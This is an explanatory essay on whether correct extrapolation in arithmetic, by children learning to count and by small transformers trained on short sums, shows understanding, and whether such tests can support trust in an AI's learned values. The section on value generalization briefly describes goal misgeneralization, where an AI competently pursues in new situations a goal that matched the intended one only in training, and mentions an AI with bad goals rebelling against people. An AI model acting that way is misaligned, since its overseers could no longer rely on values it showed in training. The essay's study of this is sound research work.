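# Does systematic extrapolation in arithmetic show understanding, and can it support trust that learned values will generalize?

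## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Systematic extrapolation in arithmetic means correctly handling numbers or sums beyond those a learner was taught, with answers that follow a rule rather than being right by luck. Children show it when they move from a short memorised list of number words to counting without limit. Computer scientists try to produce it in neural networks, the type of program behind current AI, by training them on short sums and then testing them on longer ones. Researchers in both fields often treat success as a sign of understanding. The question also matters in practice, because developers train AI systems to be honest or cautious, for example, in a limited set of situations and then release them into many others. If testing a learner on unfamiliar sums can show that it has learned the rule of addition, perhaps testing a system in unfamiliar situations can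 show that it has learned a value.

A four-year-old who can count to twenty may only be reciting a list. A year or two later the same child, who has still never counted to a thousand, may say that numbers never end. In *Everything is Infinite*, Sullivan, Cramer-Benjamin and colleagues (2023) describe an interview about such beliefs, in which the researcher asks children for the biggest number they can think of, whether they can add 1 to it, and then "Do numbers ever end, or do numbers go on forever?" In *Do children use language structure to discover the recursive rules of counting?*, Schneider, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) describe the child as working from "a finite training set". They point out that the step from there to endless numbers needs explaining, because children also memorise the alphabet and the months of the year, and no rule generates more letters or months.

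For numbers, the rule is the successor function, which takes each whole number n to n + 1. If every number has a successor that is also a number, the list never ends. Counting things also requires knowing the cardinal principle, which is that the last word in a correct count gives the size of the set. A child who touches three toy frogs, says "one, two, three", and then doesn't know how many there are can recite the number words but lacks the principle.

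Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small network on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in a fixed format such as 49+07=056, then tested it on three-digit sums such as 201+760. The training sums included every digit and every way two digits can combine in a column, but none added three-digit numbers.

### Columns, tokens and tests

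The network would need the procedure children learn at school. To add 289 and 173, they start on the right, where 9 + 3 = 12, so they write 2 and carry 1. In the next column 8 + 7 + 1 = 16, so they write 6 and carry 1. Then 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 462. In general, if a and b are the two digits in a column and c is the carry coming in, the digit to write is the remainder when a + b + c is divided by 10, and the carry going out is 1 if a + b + c is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. The largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is never more than 1.

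That leaves 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 column facts. Anyone who knows them and works from right to left can add numbers of any length. Shintani notes that two-digit sums already contain all 200. Going from two digits to three is therefore a fairly clean test, because a failure must have some cause other than a missing column fact. Length still adds its own difficulty. In 999,999 + 1, the carry passes through every column, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the inputs.

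A neural network has no such procedure written into it. It consists of layers of connected nodes, and training uses examples to repeatedly adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). If the network receives 49+07= and produces 057, training shifts the weights slightly to make the correct answer, 056, more likely next time. The examples used to adjust the weights are the training data. Test data are examples that the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only to score the trained network.

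Most of the networks in question are transformers, the type behind current language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens and produce an answer by predicting one token after another. In a chatbot, a token is usually a word or part of a word. In Shintani's network it is a single character, so 49+07=056 makes nine tokens. Each token carries a position encoding, a signal that marks its place in the sequence. In three-digit layout the same sum becomes 049+007=0056, which moves the 9 from second place to third and the 7 from fifth place to seventh. The added zeros don't change the sum, but a network that has learned to look for the first number's units digit in second place would find the tens digit, 4, there instead.

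A learner's training distribution is the range and mix of cases its examples come from, and a case outside it is out-of-distribution, or OOD. A 50-digit sum is OOD for a network trained on sums of up to 20 digits. An invented number word can serve as an OOD case for a child. In *Do Preschoolers Use Rules to Represent Their Count List?*, Sullivan, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) made up a decade called "blicky" and asked children what comes after blicky-seven, a question whose answer no child can have memorised.

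New cases are not always OOD cases. An experimenter could withhold a random fifth of the 10,000 two-digit sums from training and test the network on those, but Shintani warns against concluding much from the result, because the remaining four fifths still contain all the column facts. Testolin's survey of the field, *Can neural networks do arithmetic?* (2023), distinguishes interpolation, on unseen values within the training range, from extrapolation, on values outside it. Extrapolation to longer inputs is called length generalization. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes the usual design for addition, which is to train on examples up to a fixed length and test on longer ones. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses binary addition problems shorter than 20 digits for training and problems of 20 to 60 digits for testing.

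That experiment counts an answer as correct only if the whole output is correct. This matters because a network that got each digit right 95% of the time, independently, would get a complete 60-digit answer right less than 5% of the time, yet scoring each digit separately would make it look nearly perfect.

A rival rule agrees with the intended rule on every training example but differs from it elsewhere. In two-digit addition, the largest sum is 99 + 99 = 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when there is a carry from the tens. The rule "write the carry in the hundreds place" therefore fits all 10,000 training sums, but for 241 + 320 it gives 061 instead of 561. The training data cannot distinguish the two rules, however many times the network goes through it.

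### What it means for an AI system to have a value

When researchers attribute values to an AI system, they are mostly describing its behaviour rather than making a claim about its inner life. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, a study of the chatbot Claude by its developer Anthropic, define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence the system's response to a subjective question. If a user complains that a job does not suit them and the system suggests reshaping the role, that response counts as expressing "personal agency". The evidence for a value is the pattern of responses. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) similarly defines AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in its output, and denies that AI systems hold beliefs as people do. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language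 Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" so that the discussion does not depend on first deciding whether the mental states are real.

A system has learned a value if training has made it favour some consideration across a range of choices. Value generalization concerns whether and how that value governs the system's behaviour in choices beyond that range.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests caution about resources in much the same way that the long sums test arithmetic. A risk-averse system takes a certain $10 over a coin toss for $25, although the toss is worth $12.50 on average. Its trainers can afford to teach this only on small gambles. They want it to hold when the stakes are astronomically high, since a risk-averse AI with bad goals would tend to prefer cooperating with people to rebelling against them. Here too, a rival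 rule, "take the sure thing when the amounts are small", fits all the training examples. A system that learned this rule could calculate odds and make plans as well as ever at high stakes, and still gamble. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

### The inference, and two ways to read it

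The reasoning that leads from sums to trust has five steps.

1. A learner trained on a limited range of cases succeeds on cases outside it.
2. The best explanation is that the learner has acquired the rule.
3. To have the rule is to understand.
4. Values can be taught by example, and tested on unfamiliar cases, in the same way.
5. So a system that passes such a test deserves trust in situations for which nobody trained it.

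People can accept some of the five without accepting all of them. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) covers the first three almost in a single statement, saying that a network that learns on 16-digit sums and then correctly adds numbers of a hundred, a thousand or a million digits has "true 'understanding'". Testolin is more guarded, but also connects extrapolation with the discovery of "first principles".

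Step 2 is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on which alternatives it rules out. Pure memorisation is easy to rule out because there are 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros, and no table could hold all the answers. Steady success on randomly chosen pairs must therefore come from some sort of computation. Rival rules are harder to exclude. A rule that adds correctly up to 60 digits and drops its carries after that will pass every test that stops at 60. Longer tests can exclude that rule, but every test stops somewhere, and a rule could still fail beyond that point. Choosing among the rules that pass therefore requires a judgement about which are simpler or more natural.

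People tend to confuse two different claims in step 4. The first, the evidence reading, is that success at arithmetic is itself evidence about values, so a network that extends addition properly is more likely to extend honesty properly. The second, the method reading, is that arithmetic results are not evidence about values and only the design of the test carries over. That design is to teach a network on a limited range and then test it outside that range, on cases where the intended rule and its rivals give different answers.

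The evidence reading needs a link between extrapolating in arithmetic and generalizing learned values. Perhaps some training methods favour general rules over shortcuts in any subject, in which case good extrapolation in arithmetic would be a sign of something that also helps values generalize. But this link has to be shown, and there is reason to doubt it. A pocket calculator adds without error, but that is not evidence of honesty. Goal misgeneralization is a worry because a system's skills may carry over to new conditions when its goals do not.

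The method reading requires less. It could hold even if every network failed at long sums, because a test that exposes failure is still a good test. But it does require a way to tell which answers are right. Anyone with a computer can check a 50-digit sum, but when testing a value in a strange situation, somebody has to decide which response is right, and reasonable people may disagree. The tester also has to find situations that really lie outside the training data, which is simple when the data are 10,000 sums and much harder when they are a large part of the internet.

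### Three senses of understanding

Step 3 looks like the philosophical heart of the matter, but a lot of the disagreement about it comes from the word.

In the behavioural sense, understanding addition means reliably getting any sum right. Language research has mostly used a similar sense of understanding. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) observes that the field has largely studied whether systems can perform tasks that people believe require understanding. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* applies a severe version of this standard: a child who understands addition does not occasionally make 2 + 2 equal 5, and a model that makes such errors has not understood addition at all. That seems too severe, because people who know how to add still lose track of a carry in a long sum. Linguists and psychologists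 separate competence, what a system is in principle able to do, from performance, what it does under given conditions of memory, attention and format. A few slips may reflect the conditions. But the distinction also makes failures easy to excuse, since a model's defender can attribute any of them to performance.

In the procedural sense, a system understands addition if some internal process computes the rule. A contrasting case is "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that behaves intelligently by looking up every response in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take this example from the philosopher Ned Block. They say a model reaches "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorised input-output pairs and implements a procedure that generates the right outputs for a whole class of inputs. Good behaviour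 suggests such a procedure, but the direct evidence comes from examining the network's internal workings.

The explanatory sense is the most demanding, since it requires being able to explain the rule, justify it, and apply it in new settings. A pupil who understands addition in this sense can say why the carried 1 stands for ten, recognize that a story about two shopping bills calls for addition, and work out that 7 + 1 is written 10 in base eight. Beckmann and Queloz draw on a philosophical tradition that treats understanding as a grasp of connections, especially explanatory ones, that lets a person handle new situations and say what would happen if things were different.

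Something can understand arithmetic in some of these senses but not others. A calculator understands it in the procedural sense and, up to the width of its display, in the behavioural sense, but it can't explain anything. A ten-year-old may explain carrying well and still get a 50-digit sum wrong.

Some philosophers would say that none of this addresses whether a system really understands. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters and gives flawless answers, and Searle holds that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols connect only to other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews these arguments, reports that researchers remain deeply divided over whether language models understand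 what they read and write. Experiments on sums are unlikely to settle that question, but they can show whether a system has understanding in any of the three senses above, none of which depends on whether Searle is right.

The support step 3 needs depends on which sense of understanding is meant. If understanding is reliable behaviour, the argument doesn't need to mention the rule, and the only difficulty is inferring "any case" from a finite test. If it is an internal procedure, step 3 is true by definition and the argument depends on step 2. If it includes explanation and new uses, correct long sums do not establish it, and step 3 needs separate evidence. Trust in values probably requires some of each. A procedure that reliably produces honest answers to familiar kinds of question would be very valuable, but a system also needs some grasp of what honesty is for to handle cases where it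 is unclear how to be honest, such as when a true statement would mislead.

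## Tests and interviews with children learning to count

Children take about four years to get from reciting number words to saying that numbers never end. Psychologists divide this development into steps and have a test for each. The ages below are typical for children in the United States.

| Step | Typical age | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting part of the count list | about 2 | Counting aloud |
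| Learning exact meanings for "one", "two", "three" and sometimes "four", one word at a time | 2½ to 4 | Give-N |
| Grasping the cardinal principle | 3½ to 4 | Give-N |
| Adding one to familiar numbers | from about 3 for the very smallest | Unit task |
| Adding one to any number | 5½ to 6 | Unit task |
| Saying that there is no largest number | about 5½ | Infinity interview |

The steps overlap a little, and a child can seem to have taken one a year or two before they really have. Much of the research is about telling whether a child has taken a step or only seems to have.

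### Giving lemons to a dinosaur

Many two-year-olds can say the number words up to ten while pointing at things. Researchers use a task called Give-N to find out which of these words mean anything to them. In the version described in *How Counting Represents Number* (Sarnecka and Carey, 2008), the child has fifteen plastic lemons and is asked, "Can you give one lemon to the dinosaur?" The next request is for three. After that, the number requested goes up by one after each success, to a maximum of six, and down by one after each failure. Children get credit for a number if they succeed on it at least twice as often as they fail. Handing over three lemons when asked for five counts as a failure on both "three" and "five".

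Children learn the meanings of number words in a regular order. By the age of 2½ or 3, most English-speaking children give one lemon for "one" and an arbitrary handful for every other word. Some months later they learn "two", then "three", then sometimes "four". Psychologists call children at these levels subset-knowers, because they have exact meanings for only a subset of the words they can recite. The stage often lasts more than a year, and researchers have found the same levels among children who speak Japanese, Mandarin and Russian. Children then seem to learn "five" and all the higher words in their list together. Instead of grabbing a handful for these words, they now count the lemons out. Psychologists call these children CP-knowers, short for cardinal-principle knowers.

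Give-N is a good test of whether a child can use counting to make a set, but a poorer test of whether the child knows why counting works. A child could learn by rote to count aloud, stop at the requested word and hand over the pile. Practical details can also distort the score. Sarnecka and Carey noticed that a handful of lemons often happened to be five, so they alternated requests for five with requests for six.

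A simpler test is to let the child count a set and then ask how many there are, but this can give both false positives and false negatives. Some children repeat the last number word without knowing that it gives the size of the set. When the psychologist Rochel Gelman asked undergraduates how many blocks were in a set of 18, all of them counted, but only one repeated the last number. Presumably the others understood the cardinal principle and found the question odd.

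### Four frogs and one more

A child who knows why counting works should know that adding one object means moving to the next number word. Sarnecka and Carey devised the Unit task to check this. The experimenter puts four frogs in a box, says that there are four, adds one more, and asks whether there are now five or six. The child cannot see the frogs, so cannot count them, and guessing would be right half the time.

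Sarnecka and Carey tested 73 children aged 2 years 10 months to 4 years 3 months. Only the children who had learned the cardinal principle (CP-knowers) did better than chance, which fitted the hypothesis that learning the principle means grasping the successor function. But the CP-knowers averaged about 67%, which is what a group would score if a third of its members always knew the answer and the rest guessed. Schneider and colleagues point out that many of the CP-knowers appeared to fail completely.

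The problem was worse with larger numbers. *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* (Davidson, Eng and Barner, 2012) tested 84 CP-knowers on problems starting from 4 or 5, from 13 to 15, and from 24 or 25. *The Linguistic Origin of the Next Number* (Yang, 2016) reviews the results. Children who could count only into the teens or twenties typically did no better than guessing, even on 4 and 5. Those who could count to 30 or more did better on all the numbers, though some of them still failed on numbers below 10. The children also often did not know which of two numbers in their own count list was larger.

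Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), in *To infinity and beyond*, then looked for the age at which the rule becomes general. They tested 100 CP-knowers aged four to six on numbers up to 77. Children at every level of counting skill did better than chance on 4, 5 and 7. Of the children whose highest count was between 20 and 79, only half were consistently right on numbers they could count to. Those who could count to 80 or more were nearly perfect on all the numbers tested, including the largest. Cheung and colleagues estimated that children reach this point almost two years after learning the cardinal principle.

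A child who says that five frogs and one more make six may have the successor function, or may only know a fact about five. To find out where such facts come from, Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues (2021), in *Starting small*, gave the Unit task to 76 children aged two to four, using toy fish and starting numbers from one to five. Subset-knowers, who have not yet learned the cardinal principle, scored 70% when they knew the starting number, 50% when they did not, and 85% when they also knew the word for the answer. If the successor function arrived with the cardinal principle, they should have failed throughout. Children who had learned the principle were at chance when the starting number was five.

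In a second experiment, with 73 children, the researchers dropped the fish through a slot so nobody could see the whole set. Subset-knowers again did well on numbers they knew, and this time CP-knowers were at chance on both four and five. When the experimenter named a number and asked what came next, subset-knowers were right only 30% of the time. Schneider and colleagues suggest that subset-knowers picture two fish, add one to the picture and recognise three, without using the order of the number words. Comparing the two tasks is slightly unfair, because the Unit task offers two answers to choose from and the next-number question offers none. Still, chance performance on four and five is hard to reconcile with the idea that CP-knowers have an insight that covers every number.

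Offering two answers creates another difficulty. A child who knows only the number words up to "three", asked whether there are now three or four fish, may pick "three" because it is the only option with a definite meaning. Wege, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Children's Early Understanding of the Successor Function*, avoided this problem with a different task. They had 40 three- and four-year-olds feed wooden blocks to "Benny Bin", a small bin with googly eyes. In the ordinary version, the blocks lay in view and the child put them on a plate. In the hidden version, the child took blocks from a bag and dropped them through the bin's lid one at a time, so the child never saw a set of blocks.

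In the hidden version, a child has to make three by starting from nothing and adding one three times. The Unit task tests a single application of the successor function, S(n) = n + 1, while the hidden version requires building n by applying S to zero n times, so that 3 = S(S(S(0))).

More than 70% of the children had the same highest number in both versions. Of the 19 subset-knowers, 18 gave strong evidence that they could build, one block at a time, every number they could make in plain view. Three of the 21 CP-knowers could make six in view but only four when the blocks were hidden. They may have had trouble keeping count. One child said "one, two, three, four, five…five, six" and put in seven blocks.

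Wege and colleagues conclude that children first understand the successor function for small numbers and then extend it to larger ones. Their data fit that account, but they acknowledge that a child may instead picture two or three hidden blocks and match the picture to a word. Neither their task nor the Unit task can distinguish these explanations for very small numbers. For larger numbers, the Unit task can underestimate what a child knows, because a child may know that one more means the next word but be unable to continue counting from 24 without starting again at one.

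### Asking whether numbers end

Experimenters can only test children with a finite number of frogs, so to find out whether children think numbers go on forever, researchers ask them. In the infinity interview, they ask about the biggest number, adding one to it, and whether numbers ever end. These questions cover numbers that nobody has taught the child, but the interview relies on the child's words. Yang quotes a recorded conversation in which a five-year-old corrects the mother's count of party guests from six to ten, then to "ten hundred", and finally to "Infinity". The answer shows that the child knows the word, but not that the child has a considered view about the successor function.

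Children also say much the same about things they don't count. Sullivan and colleagues interviewed 112 children aged four to seven about number, space and time, and belief in infinity was very high for all three. In each case, the children were more likely to agree that one could always add another unit than that there was no end. An adult would infer the second statement from the first, at least for numbers, so some children may be accepting the two separately.

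Learning to count probably has something to do with children's ideas about infinity, but studies have found inconsistent links between them. In *Counting to Infinity*, Chu, Cheung and colleagues (2020) gave four- and five-year-olds three counting tasks and asked them about infinity. Children who had learned a rule for producing number words were more likely to say that numbers never end, but this skill had no direct link to believing that 1 can always be added to a number. Sullivan and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their study, knowledge of counting rules predicted the belief that 1 can always be added, but not the belief that numbers are endless. Given this inconsistency, it would be unwise to read much into one child's "yes" to a question about infinity.

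### A sudden insight or years of practice

The psychologist Susan Carey holds that children make one large inductive leap. They learn "one", "two" and "three" as the names of particular set sizes, notice that each step along the counting list adds one more object, and conclude that the same is true of every word in the list. On this account, children learn the cardinal principle and the successor function at the same time.

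The sudden change on Give-N is the best evidence for this, and the change seems to extend beyond counting. In *The Idea of an Exact Number*, Sarnecka and Wright (2013) showed 51 children pairs of pictures of snacks for a frog and a lion. They established whether the snacks were the same, then said, for example, that the frog had five cupcakes and asked whether the lion had five or six. CP-knowers were right 85% of the time, and the other children 59%. Children appear to learn something about exact number when they learn the cardinal principle, at least for five and six.

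As the Unit task shows, children don't yet have a rule for all numbers. David Barner, a co-author of many of the studies above, argues that children first learn counting as a procedure and only gradually discover, by using it, how it relates to adding one. *Starting small* reports a training study by Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues whose results fit somewhere between the two views. Practice with the count list improved CP-knowers' scores on the Unit task but not subset-knowers' scores. The cardinal principle may therefore be distinct from the successor function but necessary for learning it.

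Research on bilingual children gives Barner some further support. *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* reports that children could count sets in both languages even though they had learned the meanings of the small number words better in one than in the other. If counting developed from those meanings, the children should have counted worse in their weaker language. The paper calls the data "hardly definitive", but together with the failures on four and five, they make gradual learning the more likely account.

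Children can practise on only finitely many numbers, and success with those doesn't establish anything about the rest. The linguist Charles Yang thinks that children get past this limit through grammar. English-speaking children hear "twenty-one, twenty-two, twenty-three" and then the same endings after "thirty" and "forty". At some point they stop memorising the words and start producing them by rule. They already know that the next word after "one" or "two" means one more, and because they can now always produce a next word, they can extend this knowledge to all numbers.

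Children's mistakes suggest that they learn such rules. They often stop at 29 or 39, where they need a new decade word, rather than at random places. Some continue "twenty-nine, twenty-ten, twenty-eleven", which they are very unlikely to have copied from an adult.

### How many exceptions a rule can survive

Yang's theory makes a numerical prediction about when the rule appears. A language learner can store every word separately, or can store the exceptions and use a rule for the rest. Yang assumes that children choose whichever is faster. In ordinary speech a few words are very common and most are rare, in a pattern called Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If a speaker searches a list of N such words from the most common down, the average search takes about N / ln N steps, where ln is the natural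 logarithm. With a rule, the speaker checks the exceptions first and applies the rule if none of them fits, so a regular word costs as many steps as there are exceptions. The rule is worth having if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

e ≤ N / ln N.

Yang counts 17 exceptions among the English number words below 100: "one" to "thirteen", "fifteen", "twenty", "thirty" and "fifty". A child who knows the first 20 number words has met 15 of these, but the formula's limit is 20 / ln 20, or about 6.7. At 50 words the child has met all 17, and the limit is 12.8. The limit first exceeds 17 at 73 words, so Yang predicts that a child who can count to 73 will have the rule and be able to go on.

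Some older data fit the threshold of 73 well. In 1982, Karen Fuson and colleagues divided their counting data at 72 because they saw children begin to progress rapidly at about that point. In another study, over half of the five-year-olds could count to 100, and every child who reached 80 also reached 100. The near-perfect group in Cheung's study also began at 80, but the group below it spanned 40 to 79, so this is only weak evidence for 73 in particular. Mandarin has only 11 exceptions, which puts the threshold a little above 40, and researchers in China had reported that four-year-olds progressed rapidly towards 100 once they could count to about 40.

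An experiment also supports the formula, which allows a rule covering nine words at most 4.1 exceptions. Kathryn Schuler, Elissa Newport and Yang taught five- to seven-year-olds nine invented nouns with their plurals. When five nouns shared a plural ending and four were irregular, nearly all the children used the shared ending on new nouns. When only three shared it and six were irregular, almost no child used any ending systematically.

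Yang says that 73 is surely too good to be exact. The larger difficulty is that anyone using the formula must decide what counts as an exception, which is far from obvious in some languages. Cross-language work by Schneider and colleagues shows how much languages vary. In Cantonese, 25 is *yihsahpńgh*, literally "two-ten-five", and every number from 11 to 99 works the same way. In Hindi, 5 is *pānch* and 20 is *bīs*, but 25 is *pachchīs*.

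The researchers tested children aged 3½ to 6½ in five languages. They asked each child to count as high as possible and supplied the next number after a mistake. This prompt should have helped children carry on if they knew a rule, but not if they had memorised the list. The researchers recorded which children counted at least two decades past an error. They also gave every child the Unit task with numbers up to 271.

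| Language | Children | Got two decades past an error | Average on Unit task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cantonese | 118 | 51% | 63% |
| English (US) | 111 | 38% | 59% |
| Slovenian | 99 | 26% | 55% |
| Gujarati | 80 | 14% | 45% |
| Hindi | 91 | 9% | 40% |

The Hindi and Gujarati averages fall below 50% because many children, given a number over 100, gave an answer other than the two offered. Grammar does seem to matter when the differences are this large. The team also tested 70 children at English-language schools in the same Indian city as the Hindi and Gujarati speakers, and 40% of them got two decades past an error, much like the American children. Culture and schooling could still explain some of the differences between languages. Within most of the languages, children who were better at producing number words by rule also did better on the Unit task. This correlation cannot show that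 learning the grammar causes children to learn the successor function.

The results fit Yang's general idea better than his numerical threshold. Cantonese-speaking children counted to 73 on average before making a mistake, well past the point at which they should have learned the rule for such a regular system. Yet when asked what comes after a given number, they were right 49% of the time, no better than the American children, whose average count was 41. Some of them had evidently memorised a long list. Hindi raises the opposite problem. Some linguists have argued that its words from 1 to 100 can only be learned by rote. A hundred exceptions would put the threshold at about 650 words, yet eight of the 91 Hindi-speaking children could count two decades past an error. Perhaps they had found partial regularities, which the formula leaves out because it treats every word as either regular or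 irregular.

### Numbers that go round in a circle

All these accounts assume that a child who generalizes from small numbers will arrive at the ordinary number system. The psychologists Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield have argued that the induction Carey describes cannot guarantee this, because its conclusion also holds in a number system that loops back on itself.

Kaminski (2015), in *Young Children's Understanding of the Successor Function*, explains the objection with a clock face, where the successor of one is two, the successor of two is three, and the successor of twelve is one. In this looped system, "one" is the right word for a single frog, but also for 13 frogs and for 25. If a child knows the number words only up to "twelve" and has never named a larger set, the child's correct answers on Give-N and the Unit task fit both the looped system and ordinary counting.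 The interview might not expose the loop either, since on a clock the child can always add 1 and never has to stop counting.

This is a rival rule, as defined earlier. Mathematicians exclude it with axioms such as Giuseppe Peano's for the natural numbers, which state that 1 is not the successor of any number and that no two numbers have the same successor. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield argue that a child could rely on the induction only if she already had such principles, and then she would not need it.

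The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence reply that children already have some number concepts when they begin the induction. If those concepts are exact, so that "one" means one thing and never thirteen, the clock system gives the wrong meaning for a word the child already knows. The induction then extends a set of exact sizes and needs no further principle. Rips and his colleagues answer that exact meanings for "one", "two" and "three" still leave the later words open, so that "ten" could mean ten, twenty or thirty things. One such loop makes four the successor of twelve. The first three words keep their ordinary meanings, but "four" applies to sets of 4, 13 and 22.

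In that system "four" comes after both "three" and "twelve", which breaks the axiom that no two numbers share a successor. Kaminski tried to test whether children know this axiom by asking them to go backwards. She hid a few chips under a cup, added or removed one, and asked 35 preschoolers, with an average age of just under four, how many were now under the cup. In the main analysis, which covered 28 of them, CP-knowers did better than the others when she added a chip but no better when she removed one. She concluded that the children generally failed to show that they knew each number has a unique successor. That seems a fair description of the scores, but the scores are weak evidence that any child believes the numbers loop back. Taking away is harder than adding, and a child who cannot say what comes before five does not necessarily think that two different numbers come before it.

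Children's responses to numbers beyond their counting range are more informative. Chu and colleagues found that even four-year-olds could use rules to produce number words past the point where they normally stopped counting, which would be unexpected if they thought the list returned to an earlier word. Yang also describes an experiment by Jennifer Lipton and Elizabeth Spelke, who told children how many objects were in a set, sometimes using a number higher than the children could count. The children almost always agreed that the number still applied after someone stirred the objects, and denied it after someone removed one. They evidently took the word to name an exact size, though they didn't know which size.

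A large enough loop would survive this as well, because neighbouring sizes have different names in a loop too. Margolis and Laurence are probably right about how children avoid the problem. Children seem to expect a number word to pick out only one size, and they bring that expectation to the examples rather than learning it from them. This helps to explain how a child can learn the ordinary numbers from so few cases, but it also means that a different learner, such as a neural network, could learn something else from the same cases.

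## Studies of how children add, where they err and what transfers

"Four frogs and one more" is an addition problem, 4 + 1, so the Unit task also shows how children begin to add. A child could answer using a rule for adding one or separate facts about particular numbers, and the separate facts seem to come first. In the experiment with the toy fish, Schneider and colleagues also sorted the scores by which number words each child knew. Children who knew only "one" guessed on every problem, including 1 + 1, because they had no word for the answer. Those who also knew "two" were above chance only on 1 + 1, and those who knew "three" as well were above chance on 1 + 1 and 2 + 1. Each group had only 14 to 18 children, but the pattern suggests that children learn one new sum with each new number word.

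Counting ability made no detectable difference at this age. How high a child could recite did not predict success, either before or after the child learned the cardinal principle. In the second experiment, children who could say what comes after "two" were not reliably better at 2 + 1. If the children were adding by moving one word along the list, both skills should have predicted success. They probably pictured the fish instead. Earlier studies found that even five-month-olds can do this in some form, since they keep track when someone adds one object to a hidden one. A child who adds this way understands 2 + 1 in the behavioural sense but has no general procedure for addition. Researchers can't detect this with familiar numbers, but they usually can by asking the same question about 25 objects.

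### How addition becomes unlimited

The first general method is counting on. To add 5 and 3, a child says "five" and then "six, seven, eight". This applies the successor function S over and over, and two lines are enough to define it for all whole numbers:

a + 0 = a
a + S(b) = S(a + b)

In principle, a child who can always produce the next number word can add any two numbers by counting on, but the child also has to remember how many steps remain. *Different Subcomponents of Executive Functioning Predict Different Growth Parameters in Mathematics* describes second-graders in North America as still counting on, and notes that this puts demands on working memory.

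A child who knows that a + b = b + a, the principle of commutativity, can turn 2 + 9 into 9 + 2 and count up two steps instead of nine. Commutativity also cuts the number of single-digit sums to memorise from 100 to 55. According to *Does Multi-Component Strategy Training Improve Calculation Fluency Among Poor Performing Elementary School Children?*, children find it much easier than the principle that subtraction undoes addition, and they often apply principles of addition to subtraction, where those principles don't hold. The same paper found that training weaker pupils in addition strategies did not make them more fluent at subtraction.

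Commutativity lets a pupil add 289 and 173 by counting on from 289, but this still takes 173 steps. Place value lets the pupil add column by column instead, because the 8 in 289 stands for eight tens. This takes three steps for 289 and 173, and 50 steps for two 50-digit numbers. The procedure is a loop in which the pupil works out a column, moves left and repeats until no columns remain. But pupils meet this loop through short examples, and they can infer a different loop from those examples.

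### Wrong rules, faithfully followed

In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, John Seely Brown, Richard Burton and colleagues (1977) describe a pupil who gets 41 + 9 = 50 and 216 + 13 = 229 right but says that 328 + 917 is 1,345. The pupil never resets the carry after using it. In the last sum, the pupil adds 8 + 7 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then correctly gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 in the tens column. The hundreds should give 3 + 9 = 12, but the pupil adds the old carry again and gets 13. Brown and colleagues suggest that a child who keeps track of carries on the fingers might make this error by forgetting to fold them back down. Brown and Burton published a fuller report of this work in 1978.

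This rule gives the right answer to every sum of two two-digit numbers, since a carry from the units goes into the tens and there is no third column where it could cause an error. It would also give the right answer to all 10,000 sums that Shintani used to train a network. It fails on any three-digit sum with a carry out of the units.

When a column summed to 10 or more, another pupil wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit, which turned 2,975 + 1,828 into 3,191. For much of the school year the teacher thought the pupil's work was random. The sum came from a word problem. The pupil correctly chose to add, then used the same faulty procedure, but the teacher saw only the answer, so the pupil also appeared to have trouble with word problems. Brown and colleagues conclude that pupils are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedures.

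Researchers call faults in a pupil's procedure bugs, as in computer programs. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) attributes a bug to a pupil only if the faulty procedure reproduces all the pupil's answers on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. This separates bugs from slips, such as carelessly writing 7 − 2 = 4. *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced From Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) reports 76 different subtraction bugs in the work of 1,147 pupils in grades 2 to 5. A program that searched for matches helped identify them.

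The most common bug, with 115 cases, was to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever was on top. A pupil with this bug solves 68 − 25 correctly, because 8 − 5 = 3 and 6 − 2 = 4, giving 43. In 65 − 19, the pupil should borrow a ten, so that 15 − 9 = 6 and 5 − 1 = 4, giving 46. Instead the pupil takes 5 from 9, then 1 from 6, and writes 54. The faulty rule gives the right answer as long as every top digit is at least as large as the one below it. Perhaps some of these pupils apply commutativity to subtraction, where it doesn't hold, and treat 5 − 9 as 9 − 5.

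This pupil's test score depends heavily on which problems the tester picks, because the pupil gets full marks on problems without borrowing and zero on problems that need it. Of the 5,050 two-digit subtractions with an answer of zero or more, 3,025 need no borrowing, so a random selection would give a score of about 60%. With three-digit numbers, the score would fall to about 33%. A teacher who saw only the 60% might decide that the pupil half understood subtraction and needed more practice, but with more practice the pupil would only repeat the wrong rule.

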